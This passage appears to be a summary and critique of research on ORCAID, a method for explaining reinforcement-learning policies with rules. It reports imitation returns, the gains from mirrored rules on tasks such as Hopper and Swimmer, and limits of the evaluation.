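ORCAID's rules matched or exceeded the returns of the other imitation methods on almost every task. The rule learner Cubist did slightly but not significantly better on HalfCheetah, and its models were always larger. Ordinary decision trees and RuleFit sometimes earned less than 75% of the original return.

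Smaller errors in the actions did not always bring higher returns. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues explain that small deviations build up and lead the agent into different states. This was especially damaging on the inverted double pendulum, where the agent has to balance two linked poles. The same effect may explain why a feature's influence on the action poorly predicts the return on Hopper.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used symmetry to look for improvements. They mirrored a rule's condition along one or more features and made the agent follow the rule whenever the mirrored condition held, leaving the original policy in control everywhere else. If the return rose, the policy had been making poor decisions in that region. They ran 500 episodes for each set of mirrored rules and 1,500 for the original policy, and used a significance test that corrected for multiple comparisons.

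Mirrored ORCAID rules produced a significant improvement in 92% of the searches on Hopper, 61% on Swimmer, 38% on the inverted double pendulum, 14% on HalfCheetah and none on Reacher. The gains were modest, at most 4.2% on Swimmer and 2.9% on HalfCheetah. In a further analysis with models of increasing size, the largest gain on LunarLander was 8.2%, compared with 4.9% for decision trees.

ORCAID's advantage over simpler explanations is less clear. Decision trees did about as well on Hopper, with a success rate of 89%, and better on HalfCheetah, with 19%. On the inverted pendulum, Cubist's best gain was 24% and ORCAID's was 18%.

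The best gains are probably overestimates, because picking the highest of many noisy results favours lucky ones. Rerunning the winning rule on fresh episodes would correct this.

The improvements also don't show that the original rules were faithful. In one Swimmer example, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirrored only the second rotor's angle and suspected that the agent had not fully learned the robot's symmetry. A true mirror image of Swimmer would also reverse the other angles, the sideways speed and the torques. The new rule may simply have pushed the robot towards a better movement, which an inaccurate rule could also do. To find out how much the explanation contributed, a benchmark would need random rules that override the policy equally often.
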